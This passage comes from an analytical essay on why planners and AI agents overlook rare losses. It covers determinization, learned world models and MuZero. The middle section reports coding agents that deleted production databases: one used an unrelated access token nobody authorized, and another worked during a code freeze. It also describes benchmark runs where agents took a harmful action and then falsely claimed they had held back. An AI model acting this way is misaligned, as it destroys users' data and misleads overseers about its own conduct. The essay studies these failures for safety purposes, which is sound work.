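None of this would count against the planner if it had no better option, but server B always succeeds in the end. Its last-row figures come from $s/(s+d)$ with $d=0$, which is 1 however small $s$ is. The determinizations that Little and Thiébaux considered all fail to pick it out:

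- Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps the success on server A and the timeout on server B. B then appears to do nothing at all, so the planner discards the only option that is certain to work eventually.
- All-outcomes determinization finds a one-step plan for each server and has no reason to prefer either.
- Logarithmic costs favour A, at $-\ln 0.70\approx 0.36$ against $-\ln 0.30\approx 1.20$, because they penalise B's harmless timeouts as if they were final.

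The all-outcomes version correctly shows the destroyed table as a dead end, but it can be wrong about the state just before. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) covers a type of planning that has no probabilities and usually requires a policy that is sure to reach the goal eventually. The paper explains that every dead end in the all-outcomes version is a real dead end, but a real dead end can look solvable there. If server B were switched off, for example, no policy could guarantee the table's safe arrival, yet the all-outcomes version would still contain a plan in which the table is sent to A and arrives.

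A planner that uses the full probabilities will end up choosing server B. Kolobov and colleagues analyse problems in which some policy avoids every dead end, as using only B does here. The search method they discuss repeatedly revises its estimate of each state's cost. The estimates for dead ends keep growing while the others settle at finite values, so the planner eventually avoids any action that might lead to a dead end. If each attempt has a cost of 1, the planner switches from A to B once its cost estimate for the destroyed table passes about 137.

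As with the climber, the threshold is the number of extra steps divided by the risk they remove. Server A takes 1.41 attempts per table on average and server B takes 3.33. Choosing B therefore adds 1.92 attempts and removes a 1.41% risk, so the threshold is $1.92/0.0141$, or about 137.

Benchmarks show the same compounding with much larger risks. Pineda and Zilberstein ran two single-outcome planners on ten triangular road maps where a move may cause a flat tyre. The planner that ignored flat tyres reached the goal in 30 of 50 trials on the smallest map, 10 on the next, 4 on the third, and none on the other seven. The planner that assumed a flat tyre after every move succeeded in all 50 trials on each of the first nine maps. On the tenth, it succeeded in 28 trials before running out of time.

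Their paper gives the probability of a flat tyre as 60% in one place and implies 40% in another, but 40% fits the results better. At 40%, if the direct road has one, three and five stops where a flat tyre is fatal, the expected successes in 50 trials are $50\times 0.6=30$, $50\times 0.6^3\approx 11$ and $50\times 0.6^5\approx 4$. The results are strong evidence that ignoring a common hazard is ruinous on a long road, but weaker evidence about rare hazards, which would seldom occur in 50 trials. If the risk were one in a thousand per stop, the same planner would have had a nearly perfect score on the first three maps.

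### Foreseeing a loss without counting it

So far, the loss has always made the goal impossible to achieve. Suppose instead that in the 1% accident on server A, the table arrives safely but overwrites the only copy of an archive of old invoices. The goal requires only that the table be on a new server.

A planner with the full probabilities now chooses server A. Its model includes the accident at the right probability, but the accident completes the task. Server A is therefore certain to reach the goal, taking 1.41 attempts on average, compared with 3.33 for B. Making the accident more common can make A more attractive. If A overwrote the archive 30% of the time and never timed out, it would finish every transfer in one attempt.

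So failing to predict an outcome is a separate fault from predicting it and assigning it no penalty. The next table shows which server each planner chooses. "Priced" means that losing the table or the archive carries the same penalty as 1,000 attempts.

| Planner | Accident destroys the table | Accident overwrites the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | A | A |
| Most likely outcome, losses priced | A | A |
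| Full probabilities | B | A |
| Full probabilities, losses priced | B | B |

Full probabilistic planning takes rare outcomes into account, which is why the third row has B in the first column. But it doesn't protect the archive unless someone assigns a penalty for losing it. The penalty alone doesn't help the most-likely-outcome planner, because that planner never predicts the loss.

Something similar happened in the 2008 planning competition, where the goal for one set of driving problems should have required the traveller to reach the destination alive but left out the condition "not(dead)". According to an erratum in the International Planning Competition's *Results* (2008), a dead traveller could use an action called "ghostTeleport" to get anywhere easily. A perfect probabilistic planner would have exploited this more reliably than a poor one. Tobias Lang spotted the mistake. He and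 Toussaint left those problems out of their own tests, and they report that the error did not affect who won. Deleting "alive" from the climber's goal would have a similar effect, since climbing down alone would then reach the goal in one step every time.

Little and Thiébaux's conditions don't cover losses of this kind. They define a dead end as a state from which the goal can't be reached, so a problem in which the archive can be lost but the table is always delivered has no dead end and fails the third condition. It therefore counts as a problem on which replanning should do well, and replanning does reach the goal, even if the invoices are lost.

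Subgoals can produce the same fault even when the final goal is complete. In *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) divide a problem at its landmarks, which are conditions that must hold at some point in every successful run. They find the landmarks with all-outcomes determinization and prove that these are also landmarks of the original problem. But they warn that a planner can reach one landmark in a way that makes a later landmark or the goal unreachable. A planner that looks only as far as the next landmark is not penalized for this.

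Their program reduces the problem by giving each action a weighted average of two scores, one for the next landmark and one for the final goal. It beat the standard version of the same search method in five of six test domains, though the best weighting differed from problem to problem. The method still depends on a final goal that includes everything worth protecting.

Defenders of replanning can fairly say that whoever wrote an incomplete goal is at fault, and that no planner should have to guess what was left out. That seems right about blame, but it doesn't explain why an agent destroyed something. Whether the goal omitted the archive or the planner overlooked the risk to it, the record shows that the program chose server A and the archive is gone. Adding "the archive is intact" to the goal and running the task again would show which fault was responsible. A planner that had foreseen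 the loss would switch to server B, while one that considers only the likeliest outcome would still use A.

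## The case that agents do damage through wrong beliefs, not ignored chances

In the server example, the program always knew the current state and what each transfer could do. A third view holds that language-model agents often lack this knowledge, and that they do most of their damage by acting on wrong beliefs about their current situation. When an agent wipes a database, the command it ran was usually certain to do so, given its target. The agent was wrong about the state, the tool, or what it was allowed to do.

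Suppose the true state is $s$, but the agent plans from a different state $\hat s$. (Calling this a belief means only that the plan relies on it.) For a command $a$ that is harmless in $\hat s$ and destructive in $s$,

$$T(\hat s,a,\text{loss})=0,\qquad T(s,a,\text{loss})=1.$$

Both are certainties, so handling chance better changes nothing. A planner that considers every outcome from $\hat s$, with the correct probabilities, still finds no loss. If agents usually go wrong this way, sampling more futures won't help much, and the effort is better spent on checking the current state.

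A mistake about permission is different, because the agent may know exactly what a command will destroy and be wrong only about whether the user wants that. This is closer to the overwritten invoice archive, where the planner foresees the loss and has no reason to avoid it.

### Six incidents

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. An AI agent deleted its live production database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes the steps. The coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that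 hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. With one request, the agent deleted the volume, which held the production data.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. It may also have been wrong about the tool. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a deletion through the API took effect at once, while the same deletion in the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The agent also had no permission, since nobody had asked for a deletion. The credential mismatch was a surprise, but it destroyed nothing by itself. Railway's software then carried out the deletion as it did any valid request.

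Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). So Railway could reverse the loss, although the agent and Crane could not.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about the details, because some come from the chatbot's own account. This matters a lot for the third view, because the model wrote its explanation afterward, in answer to a question. The guess it described may have led to the deletion, or may just be a plausible story that fits the outcome.

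In the July 2026 case, the details of the command are enough to show that the loss was certain, without a confession from the agent. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. One Prisma command compares versions of the structure using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma clears and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, so Prisma cleared all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews, and rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder. Two tables disappeared altogether because the folder had no record of them.

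Antipov says the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The reported facts could also mean that the agent knew the database was live but didn't know that Prisma clears a shadow database. Either way, the command would have cleared the tables every time. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

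Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's blog, that these catastrophes are failures of tools more than of agents. This seems right about prevention, since a tool that blocks the wiping of a live database protects it whatever the agent believes, but the agent still chose the database address.

Reports of four other losses give less detail:

- TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course provider, in March 2026. The founder's post, quoted in DeepakNess' *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, blames a command in Terraform, a tool for creating and removing cloud infrastructure. The database held two and a half years of coursework. Amazon's cloud service restored it.
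- Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* prints a clean-up command that listed three project folders and then `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home directory.
- Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes.
- A user's forum post, *Critical Bug Report*, describes a database that Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped while working in the coding tool Antigravity. The tool had failed to connect to the database service, Supabase, and the user had stopped the command.

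| Incident | What the agent seems to have assumed | What was true | Chance event |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion would affect only staging | The volume held production data | Credential mismatch, before the deletion |
| Shadow database | The database was disposable, or the command was harmless | It was live, and Prisma clears shadow databases | None reported |
| DataTalks.Club | It was removing duplicates it had made | The deletion took in the production database | None reported |
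| Home directory | The command covered project folders | `~/` added everything else the user had | None reported |
| Replit | Unclear | A code freeze was in force | None reported |
| Antigravity | It was resetting an administrator's password | It deleted all the tables | Failed connection |

In the first four cases, running the same command in the same state would almost certainly have caused the same loss. This is good evidence that the losses did not come from ignored chances in the world. The Antigravity case is the most likely exception, but the user's short post doesn't establish whether the failed connection had anything to do with the wipe.

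The home directory case fits neither explanation very well. The stray `~/` may have been a random slip in the agent's output rather than the product of a belief, and once the slip occurred, the result was certain.

None of this evidence shows how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that agents finished harmlessly. Individual reports can also rest on weak evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds in September 2026, but the report is based on a Reddit post that is no longer up.

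The reports are probably also biased toward the third view. A wiped database with a written apology makes a good story. If an agent picks a server that loses one table in a hundred, and a table is lost, the owner will probably blame the server, and few people would ask why the agent hadn't used the safer one.

### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems with a controlled test of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as file systems and travel bookings. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. In the other, a single change to the request, the data or the tools gives it a reason to refuse or ask. For example, a request to copy a file into an archive gains an instruction to then permanently delete everything in the surrounding folder. An agent gets credit for a pair only if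 it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

Every tool in the benchmark is deterministic, so any harm an agent does there happens without chance in the world.

A program checks the log for actions the agent should not have taken, and a language model judges whether the agent declined or raised the problem in its final message. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all from May 2026 or earlier. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others. The next table breaks down the runs in which they should have held back.

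| | Withheld the action | Took the action |
|---|---|---|
| Declined or raised the problem | 59.9% | 2.6% |
| Did neither | 17.8% | 19.7% |

The 2.6% are 115 runs in which an agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention and consider it the most dangerous outcome, because the agent does the damage and also falsely reassures the user. In one travel task, the request contained contradictory rebooking instructions from the start, but seven models cancelled a flight before pointing this out.

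The 19.7% is less serious than it looks, because wrong reports probably make up nearly all of it. Half the tasks ask only for a report, and the models delivered wrong reports in about 38% of runs on those tasks, or 19% of all runs. Of the 115 post-hoc cases, 98 were on tasks that change something, which is about 4.4% of the runs on such tasks. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 10.1%.

These results support the third view in one respect, since agents clearly do damage in a world without chance. But they also suggest that ignorance is often not the reason. In three of the benchmark's eight categories, the reason to stop appears only in a tool's response. Liu and colleagues looked for the moment at which it first became visible in each of 1,637 runs:

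| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped correctly | 62.6% |
| Received the information and went ahead | 27.6% |
| Never came across the information | 8.6% |
| Acted before the information was visible | 1.2% |

In 74% of the failures, the agent had already received the information. Liu and colleagues conclude that these are mostly failures of compliance, not awareness. GPT-5.4, for instance, noted that a file was confidential and embargoed but analysed it anyway. In another task, the user said not to cancel a booking unless a verification tool confirmed the traveller, but the tool returned only errors. GPT-5 tried it four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled.

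The 74% somewhat overstates the point, because an agent can receive information in a tool's response without using it in its plan. One task included location records that put a user in two places about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes. None of the models tested worked out that this was impossible on foot, so they held a false belief despite having the evidence. Several relied on a checking tool that compared only the times.

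Liu and colleagues also separate how well a model recognises trouble from how readily it acts. Let $H$ be the share of should-stop tasks on which it stops, and $F$ the share of should-act tasks on which it stops. With $z$ converting each share into standard deviations on a normal curve,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big].$$

A high $d'$ means that the model tells the two kinds of task apart well, and a high $c$ means that it leans towards acting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same $d'$, at 1.78 and 1.73, but their values of $c$ are 0.47 and 0.01. These values imply that GPT-5.5 stops on about 66% of the tasks where it should and 9% of those where it shouldn't, compared with about 80% and 19% for Opus. GPT-5.5 therefore fails to stop more often than Opus mainly because it leans towards acting, and better information wouldn't by itself remove that tendency.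 Recognition also differs between models, from a $d'$ of 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so wrong beliefs could still account for many failures.

A warning mostly makes an agent more likely to hold back, whether or not it should. When Liu and colleagues told Opus 4.7 to check every request first and take particular care with irreversible actions, it held back on 92.9% of the tasks where it should have, up from 79.0%. But it completed only 56.4% of the tasks it should have done, down from 76.1%. Its $d'$, which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of task, hardly changed.

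### An unknown state is a chance too

A defender of the second view has a good reply. The PocketOS volume either held production data or it didn't, but the agent hadn't checked, so to the agent the result of deleting it was uncertain in the same way as a coin toss.

In planning under partial observability, where the agent can't see the whole state, the planner gives each possible state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. The chance that an action causes a loss is then

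$$P(\text{loss}\mid a)=\sum_s b(s)\,T(s,a,\text{loss}).$$

Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 95% likely that a volume serves only staging. Deletion is harmless in that state and ruinous in the other, so every $T$ in the sum is 0 or 1, and the sum gives a 0.05 probability of ruin. An agent that plans only on the most likely state treats that probability as 0. This is again most-likely-outcome determinization, applied to the current state instead of the next one.

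Treating the likeliest state as certain also removes any reason to check it. If a lookup takes one step and a safe fix takes no longer than the deletion, looking first is worthwhile once the loss is worse than $1/0.05=20$ extra steps. But a planner that assumes the likeliest state will skip the lookup, because under that assumption the lookup adds a step and can't change the plan. Replanning comes too late, because the first observation that contradicts the assumption is that the database is gone.

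Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the same situation a verification gap, in which an agent acts on an unconfirmed guess about the current state. They distinguish it from a specification gap, where the request leaves out something the tool needs, and an authority gap, where nobody has approved a consequential step. They suspect that the way developers score agents encourages guessing. If a benchmark counts only finished tasks, a guess that happens to be right gets full credit, while asking a question takes time and may get none. An agent trained on such scores could go ahead despite well-founded doubts.

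The reply fails if the agent has no doubt. If it assigns the true state probability $b(s)=0$, that probability times the loss is zero however terrible the loss, and an agent that weighs probabilities carefully still makes the same deletion. Abdelwahab thinks agents often have a wrong model of the difference between production and staging, and a confident wrong model is an example of this problem. Even a confident agent is wrong some fraction of the time, so the system's designer can still treat its mistakes as chance events. This is one reason to check whether an action is reversible before allowing it, however sure the agent is.

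Even where the reply succeeds, the two kinds of uncertainty call for different behaviour. Suppose one server in a hundred has a hidden fault that destroys a table on the first transfer. If a transfer times out harmlessly, that server doesn't have the fault, and retrying is safe. But if every transfer to every server carries a fresh 1% risk, the next attempt is as dangerous as the last. An agent can also avoid a hidden fault by looking up which servers have it, but no lookup can remove a random risk.

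### Telling the two faults apart

An experimenter could give an agent the choice between servers A and B from the earlier example, with an explicit instruction that the archive must survive. The experimenter would vary only what the agent learns about the danger. The table shows what an agent with each fault alone would do.

| What the agent learns | Overlooks small chances | Has wrong beliefs | Disregards the instruction |
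|---|---|---|---|
| Each transfer to A has a 1% chance of overwriting the archive | Uses A | Uses B | Uses A |
| One server in 100 like A has a fault that always overwrites the archive, and a lookup shows which | Uses A without looking | Looks first | Uses A without looking |
| Nothing, though a lookup would show the fault | Uses A without looking | Uses A without looking | Uses A without looking |
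| A has the fault | Uses B | Uses B | Uses A |

Only the top two rows distinguish an agent that overlooks small chances from one with wrong beliefs. Most of the incidents resemble the third row, where all three agents behave alike, so we can't settle the argument from incident reports. The AgentAbstain runs in which models received the warning and went ahead are more like the fourth row.

The experimenter should count how often the agent picks A rather than how often it suffers a loss. At a risk of 1%, a hundred runs would produce only about one loss, but they are enough to estimate how often the agent picks A, to within about 10 percentage points. Each row needs more than one run because the same agent can choose differently from run to run. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on each should-stop task, its result changed on 16.2% of the tasks.

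An investigator with the logs of a past incident could restore a copy of the system and run the original command many times. If the command destroys the data every time, its outcome did not depend on chance. To find out whether the agent had any doubt, the investigator could restart two copies of the agent from the moment before the command, ask one how likely it is that the volume holds production data, and let the other continue without the question, which might prompt it to check. If the second copy deletes the data, an answer of 5% from the first would suggest that the agent ignored a doubt, and an answer of 0% would suggest a false belief.

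## Whether learned world models predict failures

A planner that relies on a learned world model may overlook a loss because the model's training objective blends failures into the ordinary result, or because its training data leaves them out.

### How training can hide a failure

Suppose a robot puts a cup down near the edge of a table 80 cm high. The cup stays on the table with probability 0.9 and falls to the floor with probability 0.1. A model has to predict the cup's final height as a single number, $\hat y$, and training minimises the expected squared error:

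$$L(\hat y)=0.9\,(80-\hat y)^2+0.1\,(0-\hat y)^2.$$

The derivative is $2\hat y-144$, so the error is smallest at $\hat y=72$, the average of the two heights. The cup never ends up at 72 cm. A planner that counts a cup as dropped only when it is near the floor will classify the cup as safe.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability of the failure and $d$ the distance between the two outcomes. Predicting the average gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)d^2$, while always predicting the ordinary outcome gives $pd^2$. When $p$ is 1%, the second error is only about 1% larger, so training on squared error does little to make the model represent the failure. Under absolute error, always predicting the ordinary outcome is optimal, because the best prediction is the median, which is 80 cm whenever the cup stays on the table more than half the time.

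Averaging mainly affects models that make a single prediction. A diffusion model, which generates a video by removing noise step by step, can show the cup on the table in one sample and on the floor in the next. Most of the robot models below generate video this way, so if they miss failures, the cause is probably something other than averaging.

The likelier cause is selective data. Suppose a dataset keeps every success but only a share $k$ of the failures. A model that fits this data perfectly gives failure the probability

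$$p'=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}.$$

If the dataset keeps a tenth of the cup's falls, the model learns a risk of about 1.1% instead of 10%. If it keeps none, the model learns a risk of zero.

Selective data can also hide failures that an action makes certain. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, point out that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the scene alone nearly always predicts success. They propose that a model's prediction behaves like a product of two factors:

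$$p(\text{video}\mid\text{scene},a)\;\propto\;p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video}\mid\text{scene})\;\,p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video}\mid\text{scene},a).$$

The prior represents what usually follows such a scene, and the residual represents what the action changes. For example, suppose the action is to open the gripper while it holds a cup in mid-air. If the prior gives odds of 99 to 1 for success and the residual gives odds of 20 to 1 for failure, multiplying them gives odds of 99 to 20 for success. The model therefore shows a successful delivery 83% of the time, although the cup is certain to fall.

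*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each scene $x$ in the data appears with only one action, $\pi(x)$, a model can fit the data equally well without learning what a different action would have done. For any predictor $f(x,a)$, the predictor $h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ ignores the action but has exactly the same training error. A trained network might still learn about other actions from similar scenes.

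### Robot models

To test trained networks, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations and altered the robot's actions from some point onward, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. They then carried out the altered actions to see which failed.

One of their tests used a video model and a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They first adapted the model to the scene, using only successful demonstrations. The model then predicted the endings of 71 altered sequences that had failed on the arm. For 65 of them, an image encoder placed the predicted ending closer to a recording of the success than to a recording of the failure. This measure seems to exaggerate the problem. In a smaller test with 15 failures, 13 of the adapted model's predictions counted as successes by this measure, but at least two of three human raters saw success in only 8.

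The repair was further training that included failures. One copy of the model trained on 31 more successful demonstrations. The repaired copy trained on the same 31, plus 90 altered sequences that had failed and 24 that had succeeded. On demonstrations outside both copies' training data, the success-only copy predicted a success-like ending for 27 of 30 failures, and the repaired copy did so for 10 of 30. In the first half of this test, scores fell much more for failing sequences than for successful ones, so the repair had not simply lowered all scores equally.

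A larger test in simulation used Cosmos Policy, a model that also gives each action sequence a value, which should be high if the task will succeed. The test compared this model with a copy that had the same amount of extra training on the original data.

| Simulated test | Original data | With repair data |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a value above 0.5 | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Chance that a random success has a higher value than a random failure | 49.5% | 74.3% |
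| Successes with a value of 0.5 or less | 31.0% | 38.0% |

Without the repair (middle row), the values separated successes from failures no better than chance. They averaged 0.605 for successful sequences and 0.602 for failures, so they barely depended on the action. On another set of tasks, the model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99% of successes.

Better predictions didn't clearly lead to better actions. Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit from using the repaired model to pick the best of several candidates. In a simulated kitchen, one version of the repair reduced the success rate for opening a drawer from 28 in 30 to 17 in 30, though longer training recovered most of the loss.

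This kind of optimism seems common. Yang and colleagues define optimism bias as the share of a model's videos that show success when the actions should lead to failure. They tested 12 model configurations and found the bias pervasive, and larger models did not reliably follow actions better. The size of the bias is less clear. In a pilot study with human annotators, they report the rate for a model called Happy Horse as 62.1% in their text and 35.7% in their table.

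MiraBench also relies on basic physics to establish that its altered actions would fail, whereas Xu and colleagues carried theirs out. In the simulated test above, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Many of those alterations were probably mild, and MiraBench's may be more severe, but some of the predicted successes that it counts as bias could be correct.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *WMPO*. They train robot policies entirely inside a video world model. The model first learns from a large collection of robot recordings, most of them successful, and then from real attempts by the policy it will help train. They say this second stage lets the model simulate failures faithfully, and that imagined failures are "brittle and unfaithful" without it.

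The main results measure the policy's success, which is only indirect evidence about the model's predictions. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 real attempts per task, and to 57.6% with 1,280. The method compares several imagined attempts from the same starting point and discards any group in which all of them succeed or all of them fail, so the policy could not learn from a model that always predicted success. The trained policy also learned to lift and realign a part after a collision, which the human demonstrations did not include. This is decent evidence that the model predicts some failures in roughly the right places, but it doesn't establish how often the model does so.

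These results are compatible with the other two papers because this model had plenty of failures to learn from. The policy that supplied its data failed about two-thirds of the time, so 128 attempts contained about 85 failures. If a policy fails once in 100 attempts on average, 128 attempts have a 28% chance of containing no failures. At one failure in 1,000, that chance is 88%. An agent's own experience can therefore teach a model about common failures but will often contain no example of a rare one.

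The kind of failure in the training data may matter as well as the number. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures from a policy's own attempts with training on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. The average gap in value between successes and failures was 0.014 with the policy's failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. However, the test also used altered demonstrations, which favours the model trained on them.

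In most of these tests, the failure comes from a changed action, so a perfect model would usually predict it with near certainty. A model that misses it is wrong about what the action does, like an agent that lacks the information that Prisma clears a shadow database. Most of these tests therefore don't measure whether the same model would give the right probability to a failure that happens one time in 100.

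### Text models

In principle, a language model avoids the averaging problem. During basic training it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. If an action fails with probability $p$ and the model gives failure the probability $q$, the expected penalty is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

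which is smallest at $q=p$. With enough unfiltered records, a model would learn a 1% risk as 1%.

Later training can undo this if it rewards the model whenever its prediction matches the real outcome. In the earlier example, a transfer to server A succeeds 70% of the time, times out 29% of the time and causes a loss 1% of the time. A model that predicts each outcome at its real rate is right $0.70^2+0.29^2+0.01^2\approx 57\%$ of the time, while a model that always predicts success is right 70% of the time. The model that never predicts a timeout or a loss therefore earns more reward on average.

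*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a text world model trained in similar stages, starting with ordinary next-word training and ending with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, most of the reward comes from a language model that grades each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy. This is less strict than requiring a match, but it probably has a similar effect.

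The team also removed some failures from the data. They skipped cycles in which an agent gets an error and retries, and they dropped recordings of graphical interfaces spoiled by HTTP errors or missing files. From the remaining recordings, they removed steps in which nothing changed, usually because the system was slow. This is reasonable because such steps train a model to copy the old screen whatever the agent does. But it also removes harmless timeouts, and a planner needs data on these to estimate how many attempts an action will take. The training data does include some rare API errors from public records. Users can also instruct the model to simulate a particular failure, such as a disk that fills up during an installation, though they have to think of the failure first.

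*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) found that text models have no general bias towards predicting success. It tested 20 models on 1,632 records of interactions with code, business software, games and other systems. Each record ended in an action, and the model had to predict the system's response. The correct answers came from executing the actions.

| | Action returns an error | Action returns a normal response |
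|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 155 | 1,477 |
| Correct predictions | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| Wrong type of outcome predicted | 6.6% (success) | 1.2% (error) |

The models did much better on errors, predicting success for only 6.6% of them. GPT-6 Astra got 145 of the 155 errors right. Even the smaller model from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, with its filtered data, did better on errors, at 30.3% against 12.8%.

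Most of the 37-point gap arises because the error items are easier. Their correct answers are shorter, and 153 of the 155 actions change nothing in the system. When Saban and colleagues compared errors with normal responses from the same item templates, the gap shrank to 4.6 points. Easier items do not explain the low rate of false success as well, because a model that strongly expected success should have made that mistake often.

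But these errors can be predicted from the information given to the model. A single template produced 89 of the 155 errors by replacing the name of something that exists with a plausible name for something that doesn't, so the model only has to detect that the item is missing. The benchmark also excludes chance failures, because it requires that the record contain all the information needed to predict the response and that executing the action again produce the same response. A transfer that destroys a table one time in 100 would fail both conditions. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can work out that an action must fail, but not whether they can estimate how likely a chance failure is.

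Eighteen of its items test whether a destructive change persists until a valid action reverses it, and the models got 59.7% of these right, their second-best result among 19 skills. They got only 5.1% right when an action changed something that it didn't name, but most of those items are long audits in which one wrong value anywhere counts as failure. On the 24 items where Saban and colleagues measured the spread of an action's effects directly, the models got 51.9% right. Such effects mattered in the PocketOS incident, where the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

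Text models do sometimes predict success where the context rules it out. In one of the benchmark's games, the player had used up a crafting quota, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, describe two similar mistakes by a model that looks up similar past steps before predicting the next response in a text game:

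- In a household game, the agent tried to take a soap bottle from a bin. The model predicted that the agent would pick it up, but nothing happened.
- In a science game, the agent tried to connect a light bulb to a switch with a wire. The model predicted a connection, but the game did not recognise the command.

In the household game, the model had looked up one earlier pickup that succeeded and none that failed, so a memory full of successes may mislead a model much as training data full of successes can. This doesn't explain the wire case, where three of the five past steps were rejected commands that hadn't specified the points of contact. The new command did specify them, so the model had some reason to expect success. Zhang and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate how the lookup goes wrong, so they are much weaker evidence about frequency than the results on 155 errors. Both failures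 came from the games' rules about valid commands, not from chance.

### Whether the probabilities are right

A model that predicts every certain failure could still badly misjudge a 1% risk. Zhang and colleagues compare their model's confidence with its accuracy. In the household game, its average confidence was 99.1%, while its predictions scored 76.5% for word overlap with the real responses. In the science game, the figures were 97.7% and 60.7%.

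This looks like severe overconfidence, but the confidence score isn't the probability of an outcome. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens (short pieces of text) in the response:

$$q=(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose a response has 20 tokens, 19 of which are routine wording with a probability of almost 1. The remaining token indicates whether the transfer succeeded, and the model gives "succeeded" a probability of 0.70. The whole response then has a probability of 0.70, but its confidence score is $0.70^{1/20}\approx 0.98$, which barely reflects the 30% chance of something else. Zhang and colleagues use the score only to rank and filter predictions. It has some value for that, since the more confident of two predictions was also more accurate in 66% of comparisons in the household game and 70% in the science game.

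Their model also runs at a temperature of 0, so it picks the most likely token at every step. Even if its probabilities were perfect, it would always predict that a transfer to server A succeeds. This is roughly most-likely-outcome determinization, and it results from how the model generates its answer, regardless of what it has learned.

A direct test would repeat an action many times from the same state, count the outcomes, and compare them with many random draws from the model. For server A, 300 draws would be a reasonable start, because a model that gives the loss its true probability of 1% would produce at least one loss 95% of the time. Fewer draws may be enough if the experimenter can see the token probabilities.

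The experimenter should run the test once with the odds written in the prompt and once with only a log of past transfers, so that the model has to estimate the odds itself. The log should be long. If the chance of loss is 1% per transfer, a log of 200 transfers has a 13% chance of containing no losses, and even an ideal forecaster couldn't recover the 1% from such a log.

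## Whether learned values make up for a single predicted future

A planner that predicts only one future can still take a disaster into account if it gives that future a low enough value. The best-known agent that might do this is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record on 57 Atari games. Its learned model is deterministic, so the same situation and action always produce the same prediction. The paper leaves random transitions for future work.

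### How MuZero searches

MuZero has three learned parts:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns its value, plus a probability for each action the agent might take there (the policy).

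Before each move, MuZero runs simulations from the current hidden state, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows actions that have looked good so far, that the policy favours, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new hidden state, MuZero averages that state's value into its estimates for the actions that led there. After the last simulation, it picks a first action, usually one it has tried often. MuZero is a replanner because it then observes the real result and searches again.

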